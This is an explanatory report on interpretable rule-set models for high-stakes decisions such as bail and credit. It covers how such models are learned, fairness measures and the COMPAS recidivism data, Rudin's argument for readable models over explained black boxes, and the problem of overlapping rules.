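# Interpretable Rule Sets in High-Stakes Decisions: What Their Transparency Secures and What It Leaves Open

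## What is a rule set, and what do transparency, fairness and robustness mean?

A rule set is a predictive model made up of a few if-then statements, which an algorithm finds in records of past cases. Researchers have proposed rule sets for decisions on bail, credit and medical treatment, where both the official who decides and the person affected may want to see where a prediction came from. A rule set is transparent in the fairly strict sense that a person can read the whole model and work out its prediction for any case by hand. Whether its decisions are also fair, and whether they would hold up if the data changed, are separate questions, and researchers have given "fair" and "robust" several definitions that are not equivalent.

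### A rule set worked by hand

Günlük and Lawless (2021), in *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification*, give a small example of a rule set for predicting recidivism, that is, whether a defendant will offend again:

- Rule A: at least 3 priors, and age at most 45, and COMPAS score factor true
- Rule B: at least 20 priors, and age at least 45

Priors are earlier offences on the defendant's record. COMPAS is a commercial risk-assessment tool that American courts use. The score factor is true when COMPAS rated the defendant high risk. Each requirement, such as "age at most 45", is a condition. A rule joins its conditions with "and", so it applies only to cases that meet all of them. The cases it applies to are its coverage. The rule set joins its rules with "or", so the model predicts reoffending if at least one rule applies, and no reoffending otherwise. Logicians call this form, an "or"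 of "ands", disjunctive normal form.

A 30-year-old with four priors and a high COMPAS rating meets Rule A, because four is at least 3, 30 is at most 45 and the score factor is true. The model therefore predicts reoffending, and Rule B need not be checked. A 52-year-old with twelve priors and the same rating is too old for Rule A and has fewer than the 20 priors Rule B requires. No rule applies, so the model predicts that this person will not reoffend, even though they have three times as many priors as the 30-year-old. Someone aged exactly 45 with 25 priors and a high rating meets both rules, but this causes no conflict because both predict reoffending.

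Rule lists and decision trees resemble rule sets. A rule list puts its rules in a fixed order, and the first one that applies determines the outcome. A decision tree checks one feature at a time, perhaps age and then priors, and each result determines the next check. Every path from the top of a tree to a final answer amounts to a rule, which is why Günlük and Lawless could take candidate rules from trees. Exactly one path in a tree fits each case, whereas the rules in a rule set are independent of one another, so several or none may apply to the same case.

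That independence becomes a problem when a set contains rules for both outcomes, because two rules with opposite predictions can then apply to the same person. This is called negative overlap. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, avoid it by allowing only rules that predict the positive outcome. Other designs need a tie-break, which can introduce a hidden ordering among the rules. Some researchers also use "rule set" for an additive model, in which each rule that applies contributes a number and the prediction is the sum. Liu and Mazumder (2025) use this kind in *MOSS*.

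When no rule applies, a model with rules for only one outcome predicts the other, while a model with rules for both needs a default prediction. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, found that across twelve datasets, the rules from two established learners, IDS and RIPPER, covered on average 35% and 31% of the test cases. Roughly two thirds of the predictions therefore came from a default that gives no reason for them.

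### The COMPAS data

The score factor in Rule A comes from a dataset that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. Barenstein, an economist, described it in 2019 as perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed with COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and for most purposes defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Later researchers have used various subsets, including 7,214 people with a recorded two-year outcome and the 5,278 Black and white defendants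 in Günlük and Lawless's experiments.

These data have well-documented faults. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica dropped non-recidivists it could not follow for two years but kept 998 recidivists it could not follow for that long. This raised the two-year recidivism rate to 45.1%, compared with 36.2% under a consistent cutoff. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica also checked 400 randomly chosen cases and found that 3.75% matched a person to the wrong criminal record.

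The outcome variable is a deeper problem, because it records arrests rather than offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that reliable figures exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, add that a rearrest can show up only for people whom a court released. Rule A uses a threshold of three priors, but Bao, Zhou and colleagues also doubt that priors mean the same thing for everyone. They cite Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, where police arrested Black men constantly over trivial things. In her experience, three past arrests there revealed very little about a Black man and a good deal about a white man.

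Fabris and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, give a mixed assessment of the COMPAS data and repeat other researchers' advice against using them to demonstrate new fairness methods. The advice has had limited effect. The experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) still started from the COMPAS records, though the experimenters generated synthetic defendants with equal reoffending rates across groups to work around the bias.

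### How an algorithm learns the rules

Learning starts by turning every feature into yes-or-no questions. Günlük and Lawless, for instance, cut each numerical feature at its deciles, the values that divide the sample into ten equal parts, so the thresholds available to a rule depend on who is in the sample. With p yes-or-no features there are 2ᵖ − 1 possible rules, or 32,767 for the 15 features in Ciaperoni and colleagues' version of the COMPAS data.

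Few of these are worth considering, so a mining step first collects candidates: combinations of conditions that cover enough of the training cases. Ciaperoni and colleagues used FP-growth, a standard method for finding frequent combinations, and in most of their experiments kept the 50 rules with the largest coverage. Any subset of those 50 could serve as the model, and there are more than a million billion subsets. The algorithm looks for the subset S that minimises

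f(S) = error(S) + λ|S|

Here error(S) is the share of training cases that S gets wrong, counting both false positives and false negatives, and |S| is the number of rules. The researcher fixes λ (lambda) in advance, and each rule adds a penalty of λ to f. At λ = 0.01, one more rule lowers f only if it corrects, on balance, more than 1% of the cases, which means at least 65 of the 6,489 people in this version of the data. At λ = 0.1, it has to correct at least 649.

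A high penalty per rule (λ) can make it hard for any model to beat an empty rule set, which flags nobody. About 44.8% of the people in these records reoffended, so the empty set has an error of 0.448 and no penalty. At λ = 0.1, a one-rule model has to be right in more than 65.2% of cases to do better. Small values of λ allow longer models that fit the training data more closely, but these are harder to read and more likely to overfit, that is, to pick up accidents of the sample.

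Other learners cap the size of the rule set instead of penalizing it. Günlük and Lawless count the rules plus all their conditions, which gives Rules A and B together a complexity of 7. Their models had an average complexity between 9 and 11 on the COMPAS data but between 50 and 60 on a census dataset for predicting income, so "a small collection of rules" can vary considerably in size.

The formula f has no term for fairness or robustness. Suppose two rule sets each have three rules and make 2,000 errors. They get the same f even if one's errors fall evenly on two racial groups and the other's fall almost entirely on one group. The value of f is also the same whether or not a rule would disappear if someone drew a fresh sample. Anyone who wants these properties has to add them to the problem.

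The rule set with the lowest f is also seldom the only good one. The Rashomon set is the collection of all rule sets S with f(S) ≤ θ, where θ (theta) is a ceiling the researcher chooses, often the best achievable score plus a small margin. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one killing. In one of Ciaperoni and colleagues' experiments on the COMPAS data, the Rashomon set had 1,409 members. Models with nearly the same f can treat groups of people very differently.

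### Measures of fairness

To compare the treatment of groups, let Ŷ = 1 when the model flags a person, let Y = 1 when that person reoffended, and let A be the person's group, either a or b.

Statistical parity requires that the model flag each group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equality of opportunity requires that each group have the same false negative rate, the share of actual reoffenders whom the model misses:

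P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equalised odds requires this too, and also that each group have the same false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model flags:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

Real models almost never meet such equations exactly, so in practice researchers report the gap between groups. ProPublica's counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants show what the gaps look like for the COMPAS score itself, taking every medium or high score as a flag:

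| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (statistical parity) | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Reoffenders missed (equality of opportunity, equalised odds) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged (equalised odds) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |

The score fails all three tests. Barenstein's correction would lower the flagged and reoffended shares because it removes recidivists, but it would leave the two rows of error rates largely unchanged.

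Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equality of opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they considered statistical parity seriously flawed. A perfect predictor would flag every reoffender and nobody else. On ProPublica's figures, it would flag 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants, which violates statistical parity but satisfies the other two measures. Statistical parity also allows a model to select carefully in one group and carelessly in another, provided it selects the same percentage of each. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had already given examples in which statistical parity holds but the result is blatantly unfair to an individual. They proposed that a model should treat similar people similarly. This requires a suitable measure of similarity between people, which Hardt,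 Price and Srebro consider hard to devise.

Statistical parity does not depend on Y, the record of who reoffended, which is a great advantage in predicting recidivism. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (January 2026) proves that parity holds exactly when each group makes up the same share of the people selected as it does of the population. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends parity where the recorded outcome is untrustworthy, because parity does not use it. Arrest records are an example of such an outcome. The perfect predictor in the argument against parity is perfect at predicting arrests. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, using equalised odds means treating the difference in arrests as a real difference in reoffending.

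Equality of opportunity raises a further difficulty when applied to criminal justice instead of lending. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, so their condition protects people who deserve a favourable decision. In recidivism prediction, Y = 1 is the bad outcome, so the same formula equalises the rate at which reoffenders go unflagged. It does nothing for defendants who are flagged but would not have reoffended. Only the other half of equalised odds, which requires equal false positive rates, protects them.

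All of these group measures are what Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the predictions, the outcomes and the groups. ProPublica could therefore calculate them for COMPAS without seeing its formula. But a person who knows Rules A and B by heart cannot calculate any of them without data on the people to whom the rules apply.

### Three senses of robustness

One meaning of robustness is stability, which is whether learning again from slightly different data gives nearly the same rules. Liu and Mazumder measure it by doubling the number of rules two rule sets share and dividing by the total number of rules in both. Two nine-rule models with two rules in common score 4/18, or about 0.22. Averaging this score over many pairs gives the stability of the learning algorithm. In their opening example, an algorithm optimized only for accuracy produced nine rules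 from each of five different splits of one dataset, and no rule appeared in all five sets. The measure is strict because it counts "at least 3 priors" and "at least 4 priors" as different conditions, even though they pick out largely the same people.

Robustness under distribution shift concerns how well a finished model performs when later cases differ from its training data. Bao and colleagues observe that good reforms can cause such a shift by changing the population. If a county stopped arresting people for minor offences, fewer defendants would have three priors, so Rule A would apply to fewer people, and they would differ as a group from those it covered in the training data. Carvalho, Buhmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* that researchers mostly judge this kind of robustness by accuracy alone, which would not reveal whether errors had moved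 from one group to another.

The remaining sense is sensitivity to small changes in a single case. Rules use thresholds, so a small change can reverse the prediction near a threshold but has no effect elsewhere. For a 30-year-old with a high COMPAS rating, a third prior changes the prediction from no reoffending to reoffending, while an eleventh changes nothing. One clerical mistake can therefore reverse a decision near a threshold, and such mistakes do occur in records that staff have matched by name and date of birth.

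A model can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. An algorithm might be perfectly stable, recovering Rules A and B from every sample of Broward County records, yet the rules might predict poorly in another county and their predictions might depend on a single prior.

### What people want from transparency

People who call for transparency in high-stakes decisions want at least four things: a reason for the person affected, a check of the whole model, a check of the patterns it found in the data, and grounds for contesting the decision. Antony and colleagues connect the demands for a reason and for a chance to contest the decision with the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR.

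In the example, the reason for the 30-year-old's result is short and complete: four priors, an age under 45 and a high COMPAS rating. No rule applies to the 52-year-old, so the reason is one failed condition from each rule, which is easy to give with two rules and unwieldy with twenty. So it matters which outcome the rules describe. If a bank's rules describe who gets a loan, no rule applies to the people it turns down, and they are the most likely to ask why.

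Checking the whole model is a job for auditors, legislators or journalists. Liu and Mazumder put the limit for auditing by hand at about 20 rules. In the example, an auditor can see at once that neither rule includes race.

Checking the patterns takes someone who knows the field. A criminologist might accept that offending declines with age and still object that the model flags a 45-year-old with three priors and a high rating but not a 46-year-old with nineteen priors and the same rating. They would need to see the thresholds to raise that objection.

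A defendant can contest a decision by disputing the rule or the facts, for instance by showing that one of the priors belongs to someone else with the same name. Anyone can read Rule A's three conditions, but one of them depends on the COMPAS score, which is hard to dispute on either ground. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, derived its scores from 137 questions and kept the calculations secret. The published data are not enough to reconstruct them because, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes, the score summarises features that ProPublica could not collect. A defendant can confirm that COMPAS gave a high rating but cannot work out why.

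## Why prefer a rule set to an explained black box for high-stakes decisions?

A court that relies on a model nobody can read can give a defendant reasons either by switching to a readable model or by keeping the one it has and using a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of each result. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; final version 2019) made an influential case for switching. Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes are sometimes wrong, that secrecy hides mistakes in a model's inputs, and that people can usually find a simple model that predicts about as well.

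Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for anyone to follow, as most deep neural networks are, or if it is secret, whether or not it is complicated. She places COMPAS in the second group because its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it.

### Why explanations are sometimes wrong

An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the first one's predictions. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because if the simple model always agreed with the black box, people could use the simple model, which they can read, and would not need the black box. So if there is a reason to keep the black box, the explanation disagrees with it somewhere. An explanation that matches the black box in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant who receives one cannot tell which group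 their case falls into. An engineer looking for faults in the model may still find the same explanation useful.

Even an explanation that matches every prediction can give the wrong reason. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American crime data, so a stand-in model that uses race may closely reproduce a black box that ignores it. The explanation given to a defendant would then be that the model predicts rearrest because they are Black, which is false. Rudin prefers to call such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

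She thinks ProPublica made this mistake. Its reporters fitted a regression to the COMPAS scores and concluded that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar records. The regression assumed that the score changes linearly with age, as the company's documentation also states. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested this by looking at the lowest score at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history. These scores would lie on a straight line if the documentation were right, but they fell steeply up to about age 33, more slowly up to 50 and more slowly still after that. After they subtracted this curve, adding race did not help them predict what remained. The typical Black defendant in the data was 27 at assessment and the typical white defendant 33, so a regression with the wrong age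 curve could easily attribute an effect of youth to race.

This reconstruction is a conjecture, and is presented as one, because the answers to many of the questions behind the score were unavailable. It also does not change ProPublica's counts of false positives and false negatives. But the dispute supports Rudin's point, because two groups of competent analysts approximated the same secret formula, reached opposite conclusions about race, and could not settle the matter by inspecting the formula.

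With a rule set, the explanation is part of the model. Rudin gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan if the applicant has at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades, or meets any of several other combinations of conditions. The lender can show a refused applicant the rule that applied to them, and that rule is the actual reason for the refusal. This would still be true with hundreds of rules, although nobody could then audit the whole model.

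### Glenn Rodríguez and the mistakes that secrecy hides

Glenn Rodríguez, an inmate at the Eastern Correctional Facility in upstate New York, had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. In 2016 the parole board turned him down because of a high COMPAS score, according to an op-ed by Rebecca Wexler that the AI Incident Database reprints. He later found a mistake in one of the inputs to his assessment. When he went back to the board the next year, the faulty score was still on file. The company behind COMPAS treated the weights of the inputs as proprietary, so he could not show how much the mistake mattered.

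Rudin and colleagues conclude from this case that people need to see more than their own inputs. Rodríguez could see his and knew that one was wrong, but he needed the formula to prove that the error had affected his score. Nobody outside the company can say how much, if at all, correcting the error would have changed the score.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted less disclosure in the case of a defendant named Loomis, who argued that he could not test the validity of his COMPAS score because the company would not reveal the source code. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the court found no violation of his rights, since he knew which factors COMPAS considered. Rodríguez also knew the factors. New York's parole board was still using a version of the tool in 2023, when Fordham Law News (2023) reported on a *Times Union* op-ed by the law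 professor Martha Rayner criticising the tool's lack of transparency.

Mistakes of this kind are probably common, because COMPAS needs so many inputs. If staff got 1% of entries wrong, as Rudin supposes, and the mistakes were independent, about 75% of questionnaires with 137 entries would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁷ ≈ 0.75), compared with about 3% for a model with three inputs. In the Broward County records, Rudin and colleagues found a man with a history that included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery of a pregnant woman who had the lowest possible COMPAS score, 1. They suspected a wrong or missing input but could not confirm it without the formula.

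A simple public formula does not prevent data-entry errors. The Public Safety Assessment, which the Arnold Foundation developed for American courts, has nine factors and is fully transparent. In a California case, someone using a simple scoring system entered a much shorter criminal history than the defendant had. The court released him, and he murdered a bystander before his trial. Staff, lawyers or the defendant can find such an error much more easily in a readable model than in a black box, but only if they check. Experiments are needed to show whether people catch these errors in practice.

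Readers can also see what an interpretable model leaves out. The COMPAS recidivism scores do not account for the current charge, so a man in the Broward County data who was charged with kidnapping but had no earlier offences got a score of 1. A judge is meant to weigh the charge separately, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this and may take the score for an estimate of the whole risk.

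### A three-rule model beside COMPAS

The last part of Rudin's argument concerns accuracy, since few courts or hospitals would want a readable model that was clearly less accurate. She expects that they will seldom have to choose between accuracy and readability. Data are finite and noisy, so many models may perform nearly as well as the best one. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, and they can be of any kind, from neural networks to rule lists. If the set is large and varied, she argues, it probably contains a simple model. She offers this as a hypothesis that would explain why simple models so often do well. Nobody knows in advance how large the set is for a given problem, so the practical test is to look for a good simple model and compare it with the black box.

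Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, did this for the COMPAS data. Rudin was one of the group. Their algorithm, CORELS, looks for the rule list with the lowest f, the sum of training error and rule penalties. It builds lists rule by rule. For each unfinished list it calculates the lowest score that any completed version could reach, and if a finished list already does better, it discards the unfinished one together with everything that could grow from it. When no candidates are left, the best list found is provably the best possible for those data, those candidate rules and that λ. For the Broward County records this takes less than a minute. The result was:

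1. If age is 18 to 20 and sex is male, predict rearrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if age is 21 to 23 and there are 2 or 3 priors, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if there are more than 3 priors, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

All three rules predict the same outcome, so their order makes no difference and the list is equivalent to a rule set. It is easy to read and to challenge. It flags a 19-year-old man with no record but not a 19-year-old woman with three priors. Loomis complained, among other things, that COMPAS took his gender into account. Anyone can see that this list does too, and whom that affects. Someone in Rodríguez's position could also work out how a mistake had affected the prediction. If one of a 30-year-old's four priors belonged to someone else, he would have only three and no rule would apply, so the prediction would change.

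Angelino and colleagues divided the records of 6,907 defendants into ten parts. For each part, they learned a rule list from the other nine and tested it on that part. The lists were right in 66.5% of test cases on average. COMPAS was right in 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. The difference is far smaller than the variation between the ten rounds, which had a standard deviation of nearly two percentage points for both.

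This is less impressive than it sounds, because neither model is good. An empty rule set would be right about 55% of the time, and both CORELS and COMPAS are wrong about one person in three. The comparison also somewhat favours CORELS. Angelino and colleagues trained and tested it on records from the same county, whereas experts designed COMPAS from surveys and their own knowledge, and the test reduced COMPAS's ten-point scale to two classes. Still, the result gives no sign that the answers to 137 questions improved predictions in Broward County. The CORELS list is readable, but its error rates differ between Black and white defendants by about as much as those of COMPAS.

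### A checklist for releasing defendants

In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) compared simple rules with two benchmarks that are harder to match than a weak commercial tool: the decisions of working judges, and machine-learning models that used all the available information. They studied 165,000 cases of non-violent offences from a large American city between 2010 and 2015. In each case a judge had either released the defendant to await trial or set bail, and the legal question was whether the defendant would come back to court.

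Their method, "select, regress and round", picks a few features, fits an ordinary statistical model to them and rounds the weights to small whole numbers. The first version had five features, including unstable housing and the type of defence lawyer. Jung and colleagues could see that these might penalise poorer defendants, and after discussions with the prosecutor's office they kept only two features:

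| Age | Points | Earlier failures to appear in court | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

The judge adds the two numbers and releases anyone with a total of 3 or less. This is a points score, but with that cut-off it gives the same decisions as a set of two if-then rules: set bail if the defendant is under 31 and has missed court at least once, or is under 51 and has missed court at least twice.

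The judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimated that the checklist would have released 79%, with 13.0% missing a court date. It did nearly as well as a random forest (a black box that combines many decision trees) that used all 64 features in the records. It was also more consistent than the judges, some of whom released over 90% of defendants and others only about half.

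The 13.0% figure is an estimate because nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back to court. Jung and colleagues divided the cases into three parts. They built the checklist on the first and used the second to fit a model of how likely each defendant was to miss court after either decision. On the third, they used the real outcome where the judge and the checklist agreed and the model's estimate where they disagreed. This method works only if the records contain everything relevant that the judges knew.

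To test that assumption, Jung and colleagues imagined a hidden trait, such as a sympathetic manner, that doubled a defendant's odds of release and also doubled or halved the odds of missing court. Their estimates typically moved by about half a percentage point, or by about one point if the trait tripled the odds instead. Both shifts are larger than the improvement from 13.3% to 13.0%, so the estimates don't establish that the checklist reduces missed court dates. The finding that judges could release about ten more defendants in every hundred with roughly the same rate of missed dates is much more secure. But it assumes that judges would follow the checklist, and Jung and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that judges do not apply risk scores consistently.

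### What simplicity costs

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to structured data with meaningful features, such as tables whose columns stand for things people understand, like age, income or the number of missed payments. Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. The algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% in performance, but readable results let her team find faults in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions considerably. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Readable models predicted loan defaults as well as the black boxes did, and one won a prize.

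Jung and colleagues made a broader comparison on 21 public datasets, with tasks from diagnosing heart disease to identifying poisonous mushrooms. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Simple checklists with at most five features had an average AUC of 87%, about the same as logistic regression, a standard statistical model, using all the features. Random forests averaged 92%. Five points is a real difference, since the checklists put 13% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order and the random forests 8%.

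Jung and colleagues also derived a formula for how much is lost by simplifying a model:

AUC(simple) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC(full)) / √(1 + γ) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and γ (gamma) is how much noise simplification adds to the scores, relative to how much they already vary among cases with the same outcome. The formula assumes that the scores are normally distributed. On the 21 datasets γ averaged 0.22, which would reduce an AUC of 90% to about 88%, and one of 60% to about 59%. Simplifying therefore lowers AUC only slightly when the outcome is hard to predict, as reoffending is. But the full model here is a logistic regression, which adds up the effects of separate features, so the formula does not cover the further gap between logistic regression and random forests, which can also capture how features combine. The clearest failure was on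 a dataset of chess endgames, where the outcome depends on the relative positions of three pieces. All the additive models did badly there, including logistic regression with every feature.

*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) includes both learned rules and points scores in a medical comparison. A large language model wrote the clinical rules as a short Python program. It received a statistical summary of the training cases and a list of plausible thresholds based on medical knowledge. It then drafted a program and made small corrections over several rounds based on the program's errors. The finished program makes predictions without the language model, and a doctor can read every line.

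Xu and colleagues tested the method on two tasks: predicting depression from blood measurements in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and predicting an outcome in critical care patients. Half the patients in each test set had the condition or outcome. The table shows the share of correct predictions, averaged over three runs, after training on 10 or 3,000 cases. LightGBM is a black box made of many decision trees. An explainable boosting machine adds up one curve per feature, sometimes with a few combinations of features, so a person can inspect every part of it but would struggle to calculate a prediction by hand.

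| | Depression, 10 cases | Depression, 3,000 cases | Critical care, 10 cases | Critical care, 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Heuristic Learning | 53.3% | 56.1% | 64.1% | 70.5% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 53.1% | 65.2% | 58.2% | 73.9% |
| LightGBM | 50.0% | 68.8% | 50.0% | 74.9% |

With ten training cases, the written rules had a clear lead in critical care. Xu and colleagues also report a lead for depression, but on a different measure, F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. Their rules had an F1 of 0.623, below the 0.667 that a program would get by calling every patient depressed, and ordinary logistic regression made slightly more correct predictions than the rules. The method also relied on more than ten cases, because it used a further 1,000 labelled patients to check its drafts and choose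 the final version.

As the training data grew, the other models improved and the written rules hardly did. In critical care, two readable additive models were already more accurate than the written rules with 50 cases. With 3,000 cases, LightGBM beat the written rules by more than four percentage points in critical care and almost thirteen for depression. In the same comparison, by Xu and colleagues, CORELS trailed LightGBM by about four and nine points, and the explainable boosting machine trailed it by only one and four. Rudin's claim that a readable model can come close therefore holds up fairly well here, but rules did noticeably worse than the explainable boosting machine's curves, probably because a rule records only whether a blood measurement is above or below a threshold, not how far.

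The premise is weak for images, at least for rule sets. A condition such as "pixel 4,071 is brighter than 0.6" means nothing to a reader, and no short list of such conditions will identify a tumour. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that sparsity makes no sense for pixels. For images she proposes a different kind of readable model, a neural network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical examples, such as the head or throat of a particular species. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, but nobody could work out their predictions by hand. Free text is similarly difficult because single words mean little without context. Jung and colleagues left image recognition out of their comparison, and Xu and colleagues tested neither images nor free text.

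### The reply from defenders of black boxes

Defenders of black boxes can accept that a stand-in model is sometimes wrong and offer counterfactual explanations instead, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that they would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Software can find such a change by running the black box itself on altered inputs, so the explanation can be exactly true for that applicant while the formula stays secret. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong does not apply here. A counterfactual explanation might have helped Rodríguez, since the company could have recalculated his score with the corrected input and told the parole board the result.

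Rudin replies that there are usually several such changes, and the useful one is whichever the applicant can most easily make. One person can pay off debt and another can find a better-paid job, and the lender does not know which of these a given applicant can do. A counterfactual also does not show a judge how to combine a score with facts that are missing from the database. These objections show that a single counterfactual is not enough, though a lender could offer several. A more serious problem is that the person affected has to rely on the company to produce the counterfactual, whereas Rodríguez could have recalculated a rule list himself.

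Companies also say that they need secrecy to make a profit, and that people would game a published model. Rudin points out that a company can profit from a complicated score without suffering the consequences when a mistake in it keeps someone in prison. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model and then publishing it, and adds that academics and charitable foundations would do some of this work anyway. She responds to the concern about gaming by arguing that a well-designed score should reward only real improvement, so that anyone who raises their credit score has become a better borrower. This argument is convincing for debts, and irrelevant to age or past convictions, which nobody can change. It is less convincing for features that people can easily fake, because a dishonest applicant can also use a published threshold to decide what to write.

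The strongest reply is that a black box may be more accurate. If it detects a disease that a readable model misses, patients may reasonably prefer it. In 2019 Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. Her main policy proposal would ban black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions, but only where a readable model performs equally well. For the remaining cases she suggests a weaker rule, requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A company selling LightGBM to screen for depression would then have to publish 68.8% next to 65.2% for the explainable boosting machine and 59.8% for CORELS, and a hospital could decide whether the difference was worth giving up a model its doctors can read.

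## Does a printed rule say everything the model does?

Rudin's case for readable models requires the rule that applied to be the real reason for the decision. This holds when every rule predicts the same outcome, as in Rules A and B or the CORELS list. When rules predict different outcomes or probabilities, two of them can apply to the same case, and the result then depends on something the printed rule leaves out.

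### A flight that meets two rules

Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, a paper they revised in 2026, illustrate the problem with three rules for predicting flight delays:

- Snow rule: if it is winter and snowing, the chance of delay is 0.72.
- Evening rule: if the flight leaves a large hub between 17:00 and 21:00, the chance is 0.35.
- Late-aircraft rule: if the aircraft's previous flight was late and the turnaround is under 40 minutes, the chance is 0.68.

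For all other flights the chance is 0.15. Suppose a flight leaves a large hub at 18:30 on 20 December, in snow. The snow rule gives 0.72 and the evening rule gives 0.35.

A rule list with the snow rule at the top predicts 0.72 for a flight that matches both rules. The evening rule never decides a snowy winter flight, so its real condition is "leaves a large hub between 17:00 and 21:00, and it is not both winter and snowing". A reader can recover the missing clause from the rules above, but the tenth rule in a list may be missing nine such clauses.

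Many rule sets that their designers call unordered have the same problem, but it is harder to see. When rules conflict, the software ranks them and follows the highest-ranked one. IDS, one of the two learners whose low coverage Antony and colleagues measured, follows the rule with the best F1 score, and a method called DRS follows the most accurate one. If the snow rule ranks above the evening rule, the evening rule has the same extra clause as in the list. Readers cannot recover that clause, because the printed set shows neither the ranking nor which rules overlap.

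A printed rule can omit part of the reason for a patient's diagnosis. An earlier version of the work, *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2022), describes a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu because of a fever. If a higher-ranked rule predicts dysentery from blood in the stool, then the absence of blood is also part of the reason for the flu diagnosis, though the flu rule does not mention it.

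### Using the cases that meet either rule

Yang and van Leeuwen's remedy is a method they call TURS, for truly unordered rule sets. No rule takes precedence. For a flight that meets both the snow rule and the evening rule, the model predicts the delay rate among all training flights that met at least one of them:

P(late | the snow rule or the evening rule applies)

Suppose 1,000 training flights met the snow rule, of which 720 were late, and 3,000 met the evening rule, of which 1,050 were late. These counts include 200 flights that met both rules, of which 150 were late. If we count the shared flights once, 3,800 flights met at least one rule and 1,620 of them were late, so the predicted chance of being late is about 43%.

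That looks like a poor prediction, since 75% of the flights that met both rules were late. Yang and van Leeuwen give several reasons for not using the 75% rate. Using it would turn the overlap into a separate region with its own probability, so the evening rule's 0.35 would no longer describe all the flights that meet its condition. Overlaps also tend to contain few cases, which makes their rates unreliable, and a new flight may meet a combination of rules that no training flight met.

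TURS also penalises conflicts between rules. It chooses the rule set that minimises the number of bits needed to write down the rules and then record the training outcomes using their predictions. Bad predictions increase the number of bits needed to record the outcomes. In the example, predicting 43% where the true rate is 75% wastes about 0.31 bits on each of the 200 shared flights, or 62 bits in all. A condition on a numerical feature with 20 possible thresholds takes about six bits, plus a few more to name the feature, so adding a condition or two that removes the conflict usually saves bits overall. Yang and van Leeuwen prove that the loss grows with the size of the overlap and with the disagreement between the rules. With this criterion, nobody has to choose a penalty like λ.

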